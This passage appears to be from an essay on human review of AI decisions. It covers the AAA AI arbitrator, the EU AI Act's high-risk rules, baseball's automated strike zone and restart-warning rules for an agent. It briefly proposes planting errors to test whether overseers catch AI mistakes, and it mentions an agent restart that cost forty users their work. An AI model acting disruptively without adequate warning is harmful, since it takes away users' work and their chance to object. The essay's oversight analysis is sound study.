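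Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* notes that parties would want to know whether human reviewers had confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. But if arbitrators changed only 3% of drafts, that could mean either that the drafts were excellent or that the arbitrators were signing whatever they received. The association could find out which by planting errors in practice drafts, such as a missed deadline or a misread invoice, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its test.

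Courts have begun to face the question of how much an arbitrator may leave to AI. According to Bloomberg Government, *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first case in which a party asked a judge whether drafting an award with AI amounts to outsourcing the arbitrator's role. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect this when the award contains no obvious fabrication. The AAA's process has a clear advantage here because both sides know about the AI and have consented to it.

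The American Arbitration Association defends the human role on grounds of legitimacy. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* refers to "the human judgment that gives the process legitimacy" and contrasts the AI with a person who has professional responsibilities. This argument supports part of premise 3, that normative questions belong to humans, but it applies to every part of the award, including the findings of fact. A homeowner who loses because the arbitrator misread an email has as much reason to want a responsible human as one who loses because the arbitrator misread the law.

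### Europe's rules for AI in court

Morgan points out in *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* that the European Union's AI Act would also apply to arbitration. Morgan also doubts that human review can be thorough and still save much time.

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as "high-risk". Point 8 includes systems that help a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to the facts of a case. It also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Companies may still sell high-risk systems, but they have to manage the risks, keep records, test for accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

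The Act puts a tool that works out what happened in the same category as one that proposes a ruling, so its drafters evidently didn't regard fact-finding as the safe part of judging. They could have listed only systems that interpret or apply the law, as someone who strictly separates facts from norms might have advised. The classification is a political decision about risk, not a measurement of it, so it doesn't refute premise 2.

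Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives bias, errors and opacity as the reasons, and adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It doesn't limit this to the legal part of the decision. The recital covers arbitration and similar procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. The AAA's rules allow a non-binding advisory award, and a European version of this might fall outside the high-risk category.

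Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the decision. It covers four kinds of task:

1. a narrow procedural task;
2. improving the result of something a person has already completed;
3. detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
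4. preparing for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals can't use the exemption. Recital 61 separately excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments before publication.

These exceptions depend on how much the machine influences the decision and where it comes in the process, much as Martin and colleagues recommend, and not on whether the question is factual. Software like Insight could reasonably qualify for the second exception if it were run on a judge's finished draft. An overseer that supplied a court with findings of fact would be very unlikely to qualify, because such findings are meant to influence the decision. A tool that summarizes evidence is harder to classify. Its maker could call the work preparatory, but a summary that determines what the judge reads may well influence the result.

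None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including courts, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. So there is no record yet of how judges or regulators will draw these lines.

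### Calling balls and strikes

Baseball has gone further than any of these institutions in letting a machine overrule a person. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary space over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. Since the 2026 season began, Major League Baseball has let the pitcher, catcher or batter immediately challenge that call. Each team begins with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. A camera system tracks the pitch, and its call replaces the umpire's.

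In baseball, the umpire's call gets no deference when the machine reviews it. A pitch that misses the zone by a fraction of an inch is a ball, however reasonable the strike call was, whereas clear-error review would let a close call stand.

To make this possible, the league had to turn the zone into something a computer could calculate. In the traditional definition, the top of the zone is midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, and the bottom is the hollow beneath the kneecap, when the batter is in a stance ready to swing. The machine uses a flat rectangle as wide as the plate (17 inches), with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. For a batter who is six feet tall, or 72 inches, that gives

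0.535 × 72 = 38.5 inches for the top

0.27 × 72 = 19.4 inches for the bottom

Two batters of the same height now get the same zone, even if one has much longer legs or crouches much lower. The machine also checks only where the ball crosses the middle of the plate, while the traditional zone covers the plate from front to back. A curveball can clip the front of the traditional zone and drop below the machine's zone before it reaches the middle. An umpire who calls that pitch a strike is right under the traditional definition, but the call will be overturned if it is challenged.

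The machine therefore answers a slightly different question from the umpire's, one that is easier to measure. This limits the support baseball gives to premise 2.

The rectangle removes umpires' discretion to vary the size of the strike zone from pitch to pitch. Umpires have tended to call a smaller zone when one more strike would put the batter out and a larger one when one more ball would let the batter walk to first base. A fan might call this bias, or a reluctance to end a contest on a doubtful pitch.

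Premise 5 holds up well here because the people who chose 53.5% have real control over the calls. Each decision depends on very few facts, and the cameras measure them reliably. Premise 4 also holds up well, since the players stand within a few feet of the pitch, care about the result and lose a challenge if they are wrong. In a 2025 spring training trial, they won 617 of 1,182 challenges, or 52%. This isn't the umpires' error rate, because players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong.

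The forty people who lost work in the restart had no such view of the incident. "Reasonable care" is also hard to define as exactly as a strike zone. A ten-minute warning rule is easy to check, but under it an agent that restarted at once to save a failing disk would be at fault, while one that sent its warning at three in the morning, to people who were asleep while their programs ran, would not. Occasional odd results are tolerable in baseball because one pitch seldom decides much and both teams play under the same zone.

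The disability system has a better model for rules like this. At the third of its five steps, an applicant whose condition is as severe as one of about 200 listed impairments qualifies immediately. An applicant who doesn't match the list isn't denied for that reason alone, and the judge goes on to ask what work that person can still do.

A restart policy could use the ten-minute rule in the same way. If an agent gave the full warning and nobody complained, the restart would need no further review. If it gave less, a person would review the restart and could take the failing disk into account. The sleeping users could also get a review by complaining, provided somebody told them about the restart.
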